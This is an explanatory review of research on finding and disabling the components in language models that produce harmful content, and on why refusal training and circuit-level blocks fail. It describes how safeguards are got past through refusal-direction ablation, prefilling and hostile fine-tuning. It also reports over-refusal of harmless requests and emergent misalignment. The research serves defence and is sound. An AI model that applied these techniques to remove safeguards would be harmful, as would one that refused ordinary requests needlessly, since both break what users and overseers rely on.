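# Disabling harmful-content circuits in language models with conditional interventions, and how easily such blocks fail

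## What does it mean to disable a harmful-content circuit only when it is needed?

A conditional intervention changes a language model's internal computation only when a test on the model's internal state, called a gate, indicates a harmful request. The aim is to find the components that produce harmful text and switch them off for dangerous requests but not for ordinary ones. In this field, a circuit is a subset of a model's components that is causally responsible for a behaviour, though many authors use the word more loosely.

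### From prompt to activations to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes by predicting one token, appending it to the text and predicting again. Nearly all current models are transformers, an architecture that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes in terms that much later work has kept. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from the vector and adds something to it, and the running total is called the residual stream.

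A layer has two parts. Its attention heads, which work side by side, move information from the stream of one token to the stream of another, so that the position of a pronoun can take in the noun it stands for. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small neural network, then works on each token's vector separately. With $x_i^{(l)}$ for the residual stream of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, one layer computes

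$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Each component adds its contribution to the stream, where it stays until a later component cancels it, so an experimenter can remove one contribution and see what changes.

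Weights are the numbers that training has fixed. They are the same for every user, so editing them changes the model for everyone. Activations are the vectors that the model computes for each token at each layer, and they are new with every prompt. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), by Lee, Padhi and colleagues, lists Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta with about eight billion weights, as having 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. A hook, which is code that reads or changes activations while the model runs, can act on one request without affecting the next.

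### The proposal in four steps

1. Find the components. For one category of harm, say malware or hate speech, researchers give each component or weight an attribution score, an estimate of how much it contributes to harmful answers. They keep the ones that matter there and matter little for ordinary text.
2. Detect harmful intent. While the model reads a new request, a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) or a comparison with a stored direction yields a score. The gate opens if the score passes a threshold.
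3. Intervene. With the gate open, a hook silences the components from the search, or it adds a steering vector, a direction that makes some behaviour such as refusing more likely.
4. Validate. Testers measure whether harmful requests now fail, including disguised ones, and whether ordinary users lose anything.

Lee and colleagues gave two requests to a very small chat model, Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B. One asked for a story that romanticises suicide, and the other asked for two countries that use the euro. In the full scheme, a search completed before either request arrives produces a list of components for the self-harm category. The suicide request moves the activations towards the pattern typical of harmful prompts, so the gate opens, the hook acts and the user gets a refusal. The euro request leaves the gate shut and the computation unchanged. When Lee and colleagues ran a version without the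 gate, the model refused the euro question too. With the gate it answered, although it listed the European Union as the first country, since a closed gate doesn't correct the model's existing mistakes.

The full scheme combines parts that researchers have mostly built separately. Lee and colleagues built a gate and an intervention but did not search for a circuit. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) did the search and the validation but used no gate, so they set the weights they found to zero for every user. After this pruning, the models refused more harmless questions about financial advice, a side effect that a gate could in principle confine to the requests that open it.

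### Why refusal training looked too shallow

The usual safeguard is refusal training, in which a developer trains a finished model further until it declines harmful requests. By 2024 there was good evidence that this changed models less than it appeared to. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared how chat models and their base models predicted each token of harmful answers. The predictions differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that. The chat version of Llama-2 7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions. Such an opening can prevent most harmful answers even without safety training. When Qi and colleagues started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share that were harmful fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

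Their explanation is plausible because people who write training examples hardly ever begin to comply and then refuse, and a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces the harmful continuations that training could penalise. Six steps of hostile fine-tuning (further training on new examples) exposed the weakness, raising the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, similarly found that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal. They averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave candidate directions at different layers and token positions, and they picked the one that controlled refusal best. They tested 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Adding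 the direction made each model refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because it said yoga can be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models comply with harmful requests. On a standard set of harmful requests, an attacker with access to the weights got harmful answers from Qwen 7B 79.2% of the time, compared with 7.0% without an attack. The attack succeeded 22.6% of the time on Llama-2 7B with its default system prompt.

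Later work has qualified both findings. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. Many of the directions differ considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 unrelated ones). Yet steering along any of them produces nearly the same increase in refusals, with nearly as many harmless requests refused. *Minionese* (2026) cites work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) that found families of directions that can control refusal. A single direction is therefore still a convenient way to control refusal, though it is less credible as a full account of the mechanism.

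Shallowness describes a model's output better than its internal representations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a signal of harmfulness grows clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, when measured at the marker tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. Training can also affect later parts of an answer than it did in 2024. A staged method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of the answer from 3.3 under a standard preference-training method to 9.0, on the paper's measure.

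### Writing harm, recognising it and refusing it

"Harmful circuit" can mean the components that produce harmful content, those that recognise a request as harmful, or those that trigger a refusal. Experiments show that these are distinct, and an intervention that suits one can be a mistake on another. Only the components that produce harmful content are candidates for disabling. The gate that decides when to intervene needs the recognising components to work, and a defender wants to strengthen the refusing components.

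The best evidence for the separation comes from Orgad and colleagues. Zeroing about 0.0005 to 0.001% of a model's weights sharply reduced harmful answers under several attacks, but the pruned models could still refuse harmful requests, detect them and explain what was wrong with them. The researchers could also impair refusal without impairing the ability to write harmful answers, and the sets of weights behind the different abilities barely overlapped. After pruning, the models often refused even when asked only to explain or classify a harmful request, so a naive test would have wrongly shown a loss of understanding. Once the researchers got past the refusals, they found that the models' understanding was largely intact.

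Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, reached a compatible view by studying activations. Chat software wraps each request in a template that adds a few marker tokens after the user's last word. Activations at that last word cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the template cluster by whether the model will refuse. To test whether this difference is causal, Zhao and colleagues took harmless questions, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and asked the model whether each could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Yes". Pushing them along the refusal direction still produced "No", which is the correct answer but also looks like a refusal. The experiment covers three models with seven or eight billion weights, so it is evidence about small chat models.

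### From twelve cut connections to the work of 2026

The idea of disabling a harmful circuit goes back at least to Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, who tried to stop GPT-2 Small, an early and very small model, from writing toxic text. They treated the model as a graph of 158 nodes (attention heads, MLPs, the input and the output) with 11,611 connections between them. Then they searched for a set of connections $E$ to cut that minimises

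$$\mathcal{L}(G_{-E}, D_{\text{train}}) - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(G_{-E}, D_{\text{behavior}}) + \lambda R(E).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's prediction error and $G_{-E}$ is the model with those connections cut. The first term keeps the error low on ordinary web text, the second rewards a high error on toxic comments from an internet forum, and the third penalises cutting many connections. To make the search possible, the researchers assign each connection a number between 0 and 1, adjust it through ordinary training, and round it at the end. One solution cut 12 connections by replacing their signals with zero, and another cut 84 by replacing each signal with its average value.

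| Version of GPT-2 Small | Toxicity of its text (0 to 1) | Toxicity on the worst prompts | Error on ordinary text | Error on ordinary text after a toxic passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 connections cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 connections cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Fine-tuned on the same goal | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

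Li and colleagues judged such edits on efficacy (whether they removed the bad behaviour) and specificity (whether they left everything else intact). Cutting connections was more specific than fine-tuning but much less effective. Fine-tuning removed almost all the toxic text, but it left the model much worse at continuing ordinary text after a toxic passage. The cuts were always active, with no gate, and the main experiments included no attacker. GPT-2 Small also had no refusal training to bypass, so the result is an early sign that a behaviour can depend on a few connections, but it doesn't show that cutting them works as a defence.

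In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) judged earlier attempts to remove harmful circuits insufficient and instead trained models to reroute harmful internal states. Despite its name, their method does not locate circuits. The same year, Lee and colleagues made steering conditional. Zhao and colleagues then used the harmfulness signal as a detector and found it comparable to or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained for that task.

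Work in 2026 again searched for specific components, but without gating the intervention. Orgad and colleagues prune individual weights, and say their result offers insight into how models work but is not yet a deployable defence. In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) look for the components behind refusal in each category of harmful content, then edit under 5% of the weights so that the model refuses more in that category. They gave up run-time gating because a hook adds overhead to every answer. Across six models and five categories, their edited versions refused between 14.2% and 92.8% of harmful requests. The lowest rate was in health advice, where the line between harmful and harmless is blurred.

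### Who the attacker is

How well a block holds depends on the attacker's access. Many attackers can only send prompts through a chat window or an API. They can try as often as the provider allows, but they cannot inspect the activations or remove the hook.

White-box access means having the model's weights and activations, as everyone does when a model is openly released. A hook by itself offers little protection against someone with this access, because it is separate code and the model runs without it. A change to the weights is at least included in every copy of the model.

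An attacker who can fine-tune a model can rebuild what a defender removed. Anyone with white-box access can do this, but so can customers of companies that sell fine-tuning as a service and keep the weights and the hook on their own machines. Orgad and colleagues test fine-tuning separately from their other attacks because it can teach a model to write harmful answers again, while the others only get around its safeguards.

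Any of these attackers may also know how the defence works. An attack designed with that knowledge is called adaptive, and testing a defence only against older, generic attacks is not a serious test.

### Refusals, over-refusals and successful attacks

Three rates recur in the experiments:

$$\text{refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmful requests refused}}{\text{harmful requests}}, \qquad \text{over-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmless requests refused}}{\text{harmless requests}},$$

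$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attacked harmful requests that get a harmful answer}}{\text{attacked harmful requests}}.$$

A refusal rate means little without the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests the model refuses. In tests by Kasliwal and colleagues, steering without a gate made Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, refuse 90.2% of harmful requests about crime, but also 68.0% of the harmless ones. With their weight edit, the model refused 90.8% of the harmful requests and 2.8% of the harmless ones.

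Attack success has to be measured separately from refusal, because an answer can contain no refusal and still be useless. Arditi and colleagues count a refusal when the answer contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and they use a second model to judge whether the content is unsafe. This is especially important for disabled circuits. When Orgad and colleagues pruned a model and also removed its ability to refuse, it often answered harmful requests with incoherent text, which phrase matching would count as compliance. They score answers from 0 to 1, based partly on whether the content is specific and relevant, so incoherent text scores low.

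The results also depend on the choice of test requests. Joad and colleagues built a set in which the unmodified model refuses exactly half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. This makes the effect of steering easy to see, but their percentages cannot be used to estimate what an ordinary user would encounter.

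## How are the components behind harmful output found, and how is such a finding tested?

Before researchers can switch off the components behind harmful output, they have to decide what counts as a component. They can search single weights, of which even a small chat model has billions, or larger units such as MLPs, attention blocks and whole layers. Removing each unit in turn and reading the model's answers is feasible for 32 layers but not for eight billion weights, so most methods estimate the effect of a removal from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which some measure changes when one number inside the model changes slightly, and a single backward pass computes it for every weight. These estimates only give researchers a shortlist, which they then test by changing the listed units and checking what happens to the model's answers.

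### A signed score for every weight

Orgad and colleagues search at the level of single weights. Their method, B-TAP (Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning), starts from harmful requests paired with harmful answers, which the researchers collected from a version of each model that no longer refuses. For each pair they compute the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{request}),$$

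which is low when the model finds the answer likely. Every weight $W$ then gets the score

$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W},$$

averaged over all the pairs.

The product estimates how much the loss changes when the weight is set to zero. This changes $W$ by $-W$, so to a first approximation the loss changes by $-W$ times the gradient, which is $-I$. If the score is negative, removing the weight should therefore raise the loss and make the harmful answer less likely, so the weight was helping to produce it. Weights with positive scores should be suppressing the harmful answer. Orgad and colleagues confirmed this interpretation of the sign by removing weights from the positive end of the ranking, which made the models more harmful.

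Keeping the sign when averaging also means that a weight that helps with some harmful answers and hinders others gets an average near zero, so the shortlist favours weights that help with many harmful answers.

Some of those weights help simply because they help with everything. A weight that keeps English sentences grammatical makes a harmful answer more likely too, and zeroing it would damage the whole model. So Orgad and colleagues compute a second score on ordinary instructions and answers. Here they drop the sign and keep only the size, because they want to protect any weight with a large influence on ordinary work, whichever way it pushes. If $S^{\text{harm}}(q)$ is the top fraction $q$ of weights on the harmful data and $S^{\text{benign}}(p)$ the top fraction $p$ on the benign data, they prune the difference between the sets:

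$$S(p,q) = S^{\text{harm}}(q) \setminus S^{\text{benign}}(p).$$

As an example with three invented weights, suppose the harmful shortlist includes every weight with a score below −0.03, and the benign list protects every weight with a score above 0.01 in absolute value.

| Weight | Value | Gradient on harmful answers | Signed score | Size of benign score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.08 | −0.040 | 0.001 | Zeroed |
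| B | −0.4 | 0.09 | −0.036 | 0.050 | Kept |
| C | 0.3 | 0.10 | +0.030 | 0.002 | Kept |

Zeroing A should raise the loss on harmful answers by about 0.04 and hardly affect anything else, so A is removed. B contributes almost as much to harmful answers, but it is kept because benign tasks depend on it, which puts it on the second list. C is not shortlisted because its score is positive, meaning that removing it would make harmful answers more likely.

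The main experiments cover three chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba. The harmful requests come from AdvBench, a standard collection, with 412 used for scoring and 100 held back for choosing $p$ and $q$. The benign data are 412 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions from which earlier researchers had removed safety-related prompts. The scores worked much better when the researchers left out the chat template's marker tokens. They suspect that when the markers are included, the search picks up weights that process the template instead of weights that produce harmful output.

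They chose the values of $p$ and $q$ that best preserved accuracy on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, while keeping harmfulness on the held-back requests below 0.1. For Llama this gave $q = 0.004\%$ and $p = 0.07\%$, or about 320,000 candidate weights and 5.6 million protected ones. They finally pruned 0.0005 to 0.001% of weights, which would be 40,000 to 80,000 in an eight-billion-parameter model. If that range holds for Llama, at least three quarters of the candidates were also on the benign list and so were not pruned. Most of the weights that matter most for harmful answers in that model would then also matter for ordinary ones.

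### How much harmful output depends on these weights

Orgad and colleagues score harmfulness from 0 to 1 with a classifier called StrongREJECT. They test the models under attack because an unattacked chat model mostly refuses harmful requests and would score low with or without pruning. Under prefilling, an attack in which the attacker controls how the answer begins, pruning reduced Llama's score on AdvBench requests from 0.55 to 0.04 and the smaller Qwen model's from 0.17 to nearly zero.

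The hardest condition combines prefilling with refusal ablation, which needs access to the weights and leaves the model unable to refuse. A low score must therefore come from a weaker ability to write the answer. The table gives scores under this condition. The middle columns use the AdvBench requests reserved for choosing settings, with the best setting that lowers TriviaQA accuracy by at most five points. The last column uses the researchers' chosen setting on five categories of HEx-PHI, a separate collection not used in the search.

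| Model | Unpruned, AdvBench | Pruned, AdvBench | Pruned, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

The last column is the better guide to how far the finding generalises, and the effect there is much weaker. Unpruned Llama scores 0.67 on those requests, so pruning removed about half of its harmfulness under this attack. The largest model still scored 0.46. Orgad and colleagues are right that a very small set of weights has a very large effect, but much harmful output doesn't depend on those weights.

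Pruning reduced ordinary performance modestly on most measures. TriviaQA accuracy fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the smaller Qwen, and average accuracy on a group of reasoning tests fell by four to five points. Instruction following declined most, partly because the pruned models refused more readily.

How cleanly the weights behind harmful output separate from the rest depends heavily on the model's training. Orgad and colleagues pruned base and chat models at many strengths to measure how much harmfulness they could remove for a given loss of accuracy. Under prefilling, with a loss of up to five accuracy points allowed, they removed 92.2% of the harmfulness in the chat version of Llama but only 47.5% in the base version. They also pruned published checkpoints from successive training stages of OLMo 3 7B. With refusal ablated and a loss of up to ten points allowed,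 pruning removed 38.5% of the harmfulness after training on example answers and 94.1% after the next stage, which trains the model to prefer acceptable answers over unacceptable ones.

The researchers think safety training concentrates the mechanism for harmful answers in a smaller and more separable set of weights. The evidence is consistent with this, but later checkpoints have also had more training of every kind, and the researchers say a controlled experiment is needed to isolate the cause. Model size also affects separability. They could not separate harmful output from general ability in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen. They could in the 7-billion version, but with a considerable trade-off, and separation was cleanest in the two larger models. Findings from very small models may therefore not apply to large ones.

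### Scoring components along a path

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in 2024, works on activations instead of weights. It compares two runs of the same model, one on a harmful prompt and one on a benign prompt, and estimates how much each part of the computation contributes to the difference in behaviour. The original version scores edges, which are the connections between components.

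The method combines two ideas. Attribution patching estimates what would happen if an experimenter replaced a component's activation in one run with its activation from the other. The estimate is the difference between the two activations, multiplied by the gradient of some measure of behaviour. Integrated gradients then corrects a weakness in that estimate by averaging the gradient over several points on the path between the two states. For a component $u$ with activation $a_u$ and a behavioural measure $J$, the general form with $m$ steps is

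$$\text{score}(u) = \big(a_u^{\text{harm}} - a_u^{\text{benign}}\big) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{a_u} J\Big|_{\,\text{point } k \text{ on the path}}.$$

Averaging the gradient over the path can detect an effect that the one-point estimate misses. For example, suppose an activation is 0 on the benign prompt and 4 on the harmful one, and $J$ rises from 0 to 1 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The gradient is zero at the harmful end, so the one-point estimate gives the component a score of zero even though the component accounts for the entire change in $J$. The average gradient over the whole path is 1/4, and multiplying it by the activation difference of 4 gives 1, the true change in $J$.

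Kasliwal and colleagues apply EAP-IG to refusal. They build pairs of prompts on the same topic and in the same style, where the model should refuse one and answer the other, and more than a hundred stock openings for each kind of reply. From these they derive two reference distributions over the next token, one typical of refusing and one typical of complying. Their measure is

$$J = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{refuse}} \,\|\, p_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{comply}} \,\|\, p_\theta),$$

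where $p_\theta$ is the model's own prediction and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. As written, $J$ falls when the model moves towards refusing, although Kasliwal and colleagues describe it as rising. The slip doesn't affect the ranking, because they average the absolute values of the scores over all the pairs.

Because the ranking uses absolute values, a component that promotes refusal can rank as high as one that suppresses it, a distinction that B-TAP's signed score preserves. Kasliwal and colleagues also restrict the search to the second matrix of each MLP, which writes back to the residual stream, and select the same fraction of components in every layer. Their "circuit" is therefore a set of MLP channels spread over the whole model by design, so it can't show which layers matter most or whether attention contributes. It is also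 a circuit for refusing, so someone who wants to disable the components that produce harmful text can reuse the method but not these components.

### Do the components sit in particular layers?

If harmful output depended on a few neighbouring layers, those layers would be the obvious place for a hook. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) looked for such a place in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* using causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Here, the cause is the prompt and the intermediate step is one component of the model.

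They pair each harmful prompt with a harmless near-copy, such as a request for a tutorial on making a bomb and one on making a book. They run both prompts, then run the harmful one again with a single component's activation swapped for its value in the harmless run. The indirect effect of a component $M$ is the distance by which the swap moves the prediction towards the harmless one:

$$\mathrm{IE}(M) = \lVert P_{\text{harmful}} - P_{\text{harmless}} \rVert - \lVert P^{*}_{\text{harmful}}(M) - P_{\text{harmless}} \rVert.$$

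Here $P$ is the probability distribution over the next token and the bars denote the sum of absolute differences, so the result lies between −2 and 2. In six Qwen and Llama models of one to seven billion parameters, the effect was near zero through the middle layers, rose in the late layers and turned negative in the final layer. The late MLPs had positive effects, about 0.15 in the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B and 0.05 in the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B, while attention blocks mostly stayed near zero. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that late MLPs generate the harmful content and pass a signal to the last layer, which controls whether the content appears.

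The evidence for late MLPs deserves more weight than the evidence for whole layers. In the layer experiment, Ganguli and Moraffah say they replace all hidden states at a layer with their harmless counterparts. If those hidden states were the full residual stream, everything after that layer would match the harmless run, and every layer would show the same maximal effect. The pattern they report must therefore come from a narrower replacement. For the MLPs, they specify that they swap only the block's own output, before it is added to the residual stream, which avoids this problem.

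The measure also covers only one token, so it reflects the choice between refusing and complying more than the ability to write a harmful answer. The paired prompts also differ in topic, so a late MLP that helps predict words about books instead of bombs would show an effect even if it had no special connection to harm. In the bomb and book example, swapping one of the late layers changed the most likely next token from "calor" to "shelter", which is hard to read as a switch between refusing and complying. Swapping small blocks of neurons produced no significant effect. Ganguli and Moraffah take this as a sign that a sparse set of neurons is responsible, but an effect spread thinly over many neurons would produce the same result.

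Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, studied toxic language in five models of one to three billion parameters. One of their two methods averages each layer's activations over 2,500 toxic prompts and 2,500 neutral ones, and ranks layers by the total difference between the averages. A hook then scales down the output of the top layers. The other method ranks layers by how much more strongly their gradients respond to toxic text, and then edits the weights. If $\mu_T$ is the average toxic input to a weight matrix $W$ and $\delta$ is the difference between the toxic and neutral averages, the edit is

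$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \alpha\,\frac{\delta\,\mu_T^{\top}}{\lVert \mu_T \rVert^2},$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength. The more an input resembles $\mu_T$, the more of the toxic direction the edited matrix subtracts. An input at right angles to $\mu_T$ passes through unchanged. Neutral text is unlikely to meet that condition fully, because it shares its grammar and much of its content with the toxic text.

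The layers identified differ from model to model. The strongest signal came from the MLPs of layers 1 to 5 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, from early layers in TinyLlama (about one billion parameters), and from layers 19 to 23 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B. In Gemma 2B, the later attention blocks stood out. Editing MLPs reduced the share of outputs that PolyGuard, a safety classifier, marked as unsafe by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama, whereas editing attention raised it by 4.6 and 3.6. For some attention edits, LlamaGuard, a second classifier, showed a change in the opposite direction.

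Comparing activations on toxic and neutral prompts shows where the model represents toxic input, which may not be where it produces toxic output. The layer rankings are therefore weaker evidence than the edits, and even the edits compare MLPs with attention, not the chosen layers with random ones. A safety score can also mislead when an edit damages the model. After a very strong edit to ten layers of Llama, the share of outputs that PolyGuard marked as unsafe fell from 39.8% to zero. But the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 22 to more than 9,000, and its output was no longer coherent.

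To test where the weights they had identified are located, Orgad and colleagues pruned only those within a continuous range of layers. They counted a range as sufficient if pruning there brought the harmfulness score within 0.05 of the score after full pruning. In Llama 3.1 8B, pruning only the weights in the second half of the model left the score at 0.67, the same as no pruning. Pruning only those in the first half reduced it to 0.41, and the shortest sufficient range covered 16 of the 32 layers. In the two Qwen models, no range of half the layers or fewer was sufficient. For refusal, by contrast, intervening on five to seven consecutive layers reproduced the effect of intervening on the whole model.

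The three groups agree that some parts of a model matter far more than others, and that changing those parts can reduce harmful output. Beniwal and Singh, and Ganguli and Moraffah, both find that MLPs are the better target, and both point to late layers in Llama 3.2 3B. Orgad and colleagues score attention and MLP weights together and don't single out either. Their results are also evidence against a single late source of harmful output, though the findings may differ because the studies asked different questions. A late MLP can strongly affect the first token of a reply while the weights needed to write the rest are in earlier layers. For now, a defender can't assume that the right layers to target in one model will be right in another.

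### Random weights, runners-up and facts

Almost any damage to a model might make it worse at elaborate answers, including harmful ones, so a drop in harmfulness after pruning doesn't by itself show that the search found components specific to harmful output. Orgad and colleagues ran three controls to rule out this explanation.

In the simplest test, the researchers zeroed random weights instead of the ones they had identified. They matched the two sets by the number and sizes of the weights in every weight matrix, with no overlap between them. Over three random draws, harmfulness stayed at its original level under every attack, and ordinary performance didn't change. At this scale, then, the effect depends on which weights are removed rather than how many. The result rules out generic damage, but the test is easy to pass because most individual weights in a large model have little effect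 on anything.

In a more demanding control, the researchers left the top-ranked weights in place and pruned the next group of about the same size. This also reduced harmfulness, but consistently less than pruning the top group. The two groups gave similar results under prefilling alone, and the gap widened under the hardest attack and in the larger models. In Llama, pruning the second group was only slightly less effective, but it damaged instruction following more. The ranking is therefore informative, but the weights' effect on harmfulness declines gradually along it. Because no natural boundary separates the harmful-generation weights from the rest, the size of the set reflects the researchers' trade-off between harm and usefulness as much as anything in the model.

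As a third control, the researchers tested whether B-TAP would make any ability look separable. They ran the same procedure on 1,000 TriviaQA questions to find the weights behind factual knowledge. Pruning those weights reduced factual accuracy and harmful output roughly in proportion in all three models. By contrast, the researchers could remove much of the harmful output while preserving factual knowledge.

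This makes it much less likely that the separation is an artefact of the method, though the comparison is somewhat uneven. Factual recall is a broad ability, and a specific harmful answer needs facts, so one would expect the damage to spread. A narrow, harmless kind of writing, such as recipes or legal letters, would be a closer match. If B-TAP could isolate those just as easily, the separation would be little evidence of anything particular to harm. Orgad and colleagues don't claim that harmfulness is unique in this respect.

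Two of their other experiments help fill the gap. In Llama, they failed to find weights whose removal would impair the detection of harmful requests without also impairing factual accuracy and coherence. So the method can fail even on a narrow ability closely related to harm. They did succeed with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad advice, such as risky investments, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Pruning weights before fine-tuning reduced this spread, while the model still learned the narrow behaviour. Removing the harmful-generation weights reduced the spread much less and less reliably, which suggests that those weights don't simply support bad behaviour in general.

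### When the lowest-scored components also work

Kasliwal and colleagues tested their refusal circuit by applying the same training procedure to the components with the lowest attribution scores and comparing the results with those for the highest-scored components. Each cell below gives the percentages of harmful and harmless requests refused, in that order.

| Category | Gemma-3-4B, highest-scored | Gemma-3-4B, lowest-scored | Llama 3.2 3B, highest-scored | Llama 3.2 3B, lowest-scored |
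|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 88.2 / 1.2 | 91.0 / 12.8 | 80.4 / 1.8 | 91.2 / 23.8 |
| Hate | 86.4 / 1.0 | 89.2 / 1.6 | 79.2 / 1.0 | 59.0 / 1.2 |
| Health | 47.2 / 1.0 | 82.8 / 36.4 | 34.4 / 3.4 | 21.0 / 1.3 |
| Legal | 24.4 / 2.8 | 82.0 / 37.6 | 27.8 / 4.8 | 7.6 / 0.2 |
| Sexual | 93.8 / 4.6 | 84.6 / 15.4 | 52.0 / 6.2 | 12.8 / 1.0 |

In Gemma, editing the lowest-scored components produced more refusals of harmful requests than editing the highest-scored ones, the supposed circuit, in four of the five categories. These edits should have had little effect if only the high-scoring components could produce refusals. They also usually caused far more over-refusal, at 37.6% against 2.8% for legal requests. Hate speech was an exception, where editing the lowest-scored components produced at least as many refusals of harmful requests with almost no extra over-refusal.

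In Llama, the control result was closer to what the researchers hoped for. Editing the lowest-scored components had little effect for health, legal and sexual content. For crime, however, it again raised refusals above the level of the real circuit, and the model refused 23.8% of harmless requests. Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that editing the wrong components destroys selectivity in Gemma and fails to induce refusal in Llama. Their numbers support this in most categories, but not for hate in Gemma or crime in Llama.

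The scores seem to help find places where an edit can distinguish harmful from harmless requests, but edits in other places can also produce refusals. This is partly because Kasliwal and colleagues train the selected components, and training can teach a component to do something it never did before. A cleaner comparison would adjust the strength of each edit until both refused the same share of harmful requests, then compare over-refusal. It would also include randomly chosen components and more than the single random seed they used.

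### Necessary parts, sufficient parts and repair

A set of components is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the set can produce the behaviour with everything else disabled. A car's spark plugs, for example, are necessary for it to run but not sufficient.

Orgad and colleagues claim only that the weights they identified are necessary for harmful output. When they kept just those weights and zeroed the rest, the model collapsed, because writing a harmful answer also takes grammar, factual knowledge and much else. Necessity is the more useful property for a defender, who wants to stop the behaviour and doesn't need to reproduce it in isolation. But the weights are only partly necessary, since the largest model still scored 0.46 under the hardest attack with those weights removed.

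EAP-IG is designed to find faithful circuits, meaning that removing the computation outside the circuit should leave the behaviour unchanged. This property is closer to sufficiency. Kasliwal and colleagues chose the method for that reason, but their inverse-circuit control tests the effect of an edit, not faithfulness. They also warn that redundant pathways may remain outside the components they select.

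Redundancy matters because language models can compensate for damage while they run. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled single attention layers in a seven-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts. A later layer often made up part of the loss by contributing more. They also found late MLPs that normally suppress the most likely token but suppress it less when an earlier layer contributes less. This compensation happens within a single pass through the model, without new training. The researchers were surprised to find it in a model trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages backups.

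Because of self-repair, an experimenter who removes an important component may see only a small change and dismiss the component as unimportant. Gradient scores can similarly miss two components that are each enough to produce an answer. A small change to one may make no difference, so both can score near zero even though removing both would have a large effect. When a defender disables one route to harmful output, another may also take over. The harmful output left after B-TAP is consistent with this, but nobody has shown that this is the cause.

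### The best place to edit

Even a correct location may be a poor guide to where a change will work. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed this for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* Earlier researchers had located facts by disrupting a model's input, restoring the normal activations at one layer at a time, and noting which layer brought the right answer back. They then edited the weights near that layer to replace the fact with a new one. Hase and colleagues could change a fact by editing layers far from where the search had placed it, and the search results were essentially no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit. In one variant of the task, the search results were related to editing success, but knowing which layer had been edited predicted success far better.

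The inverse-circuit results look like a safety example of the same thing. Gemma's lowest-scored components had little measured influence on refusal, but training them still made the model refuse.

B-TAP answers this objection well. Hase and colleagues studied the gap between restoring activations to find a fact and rewriting weights to change it. B-TAP uses the gradient only to select candidate weights, then tests them by zeroing them and measuring what the model writes, so the test is the same operation as the proposed change. Orgad and colleagues add that this avoids having to choose which token position to alter and what to replace the activation with, as activation methods require. Self-repair also threatens their conclusion less, because any compensation within the model has already affected the answer by the time they score it.

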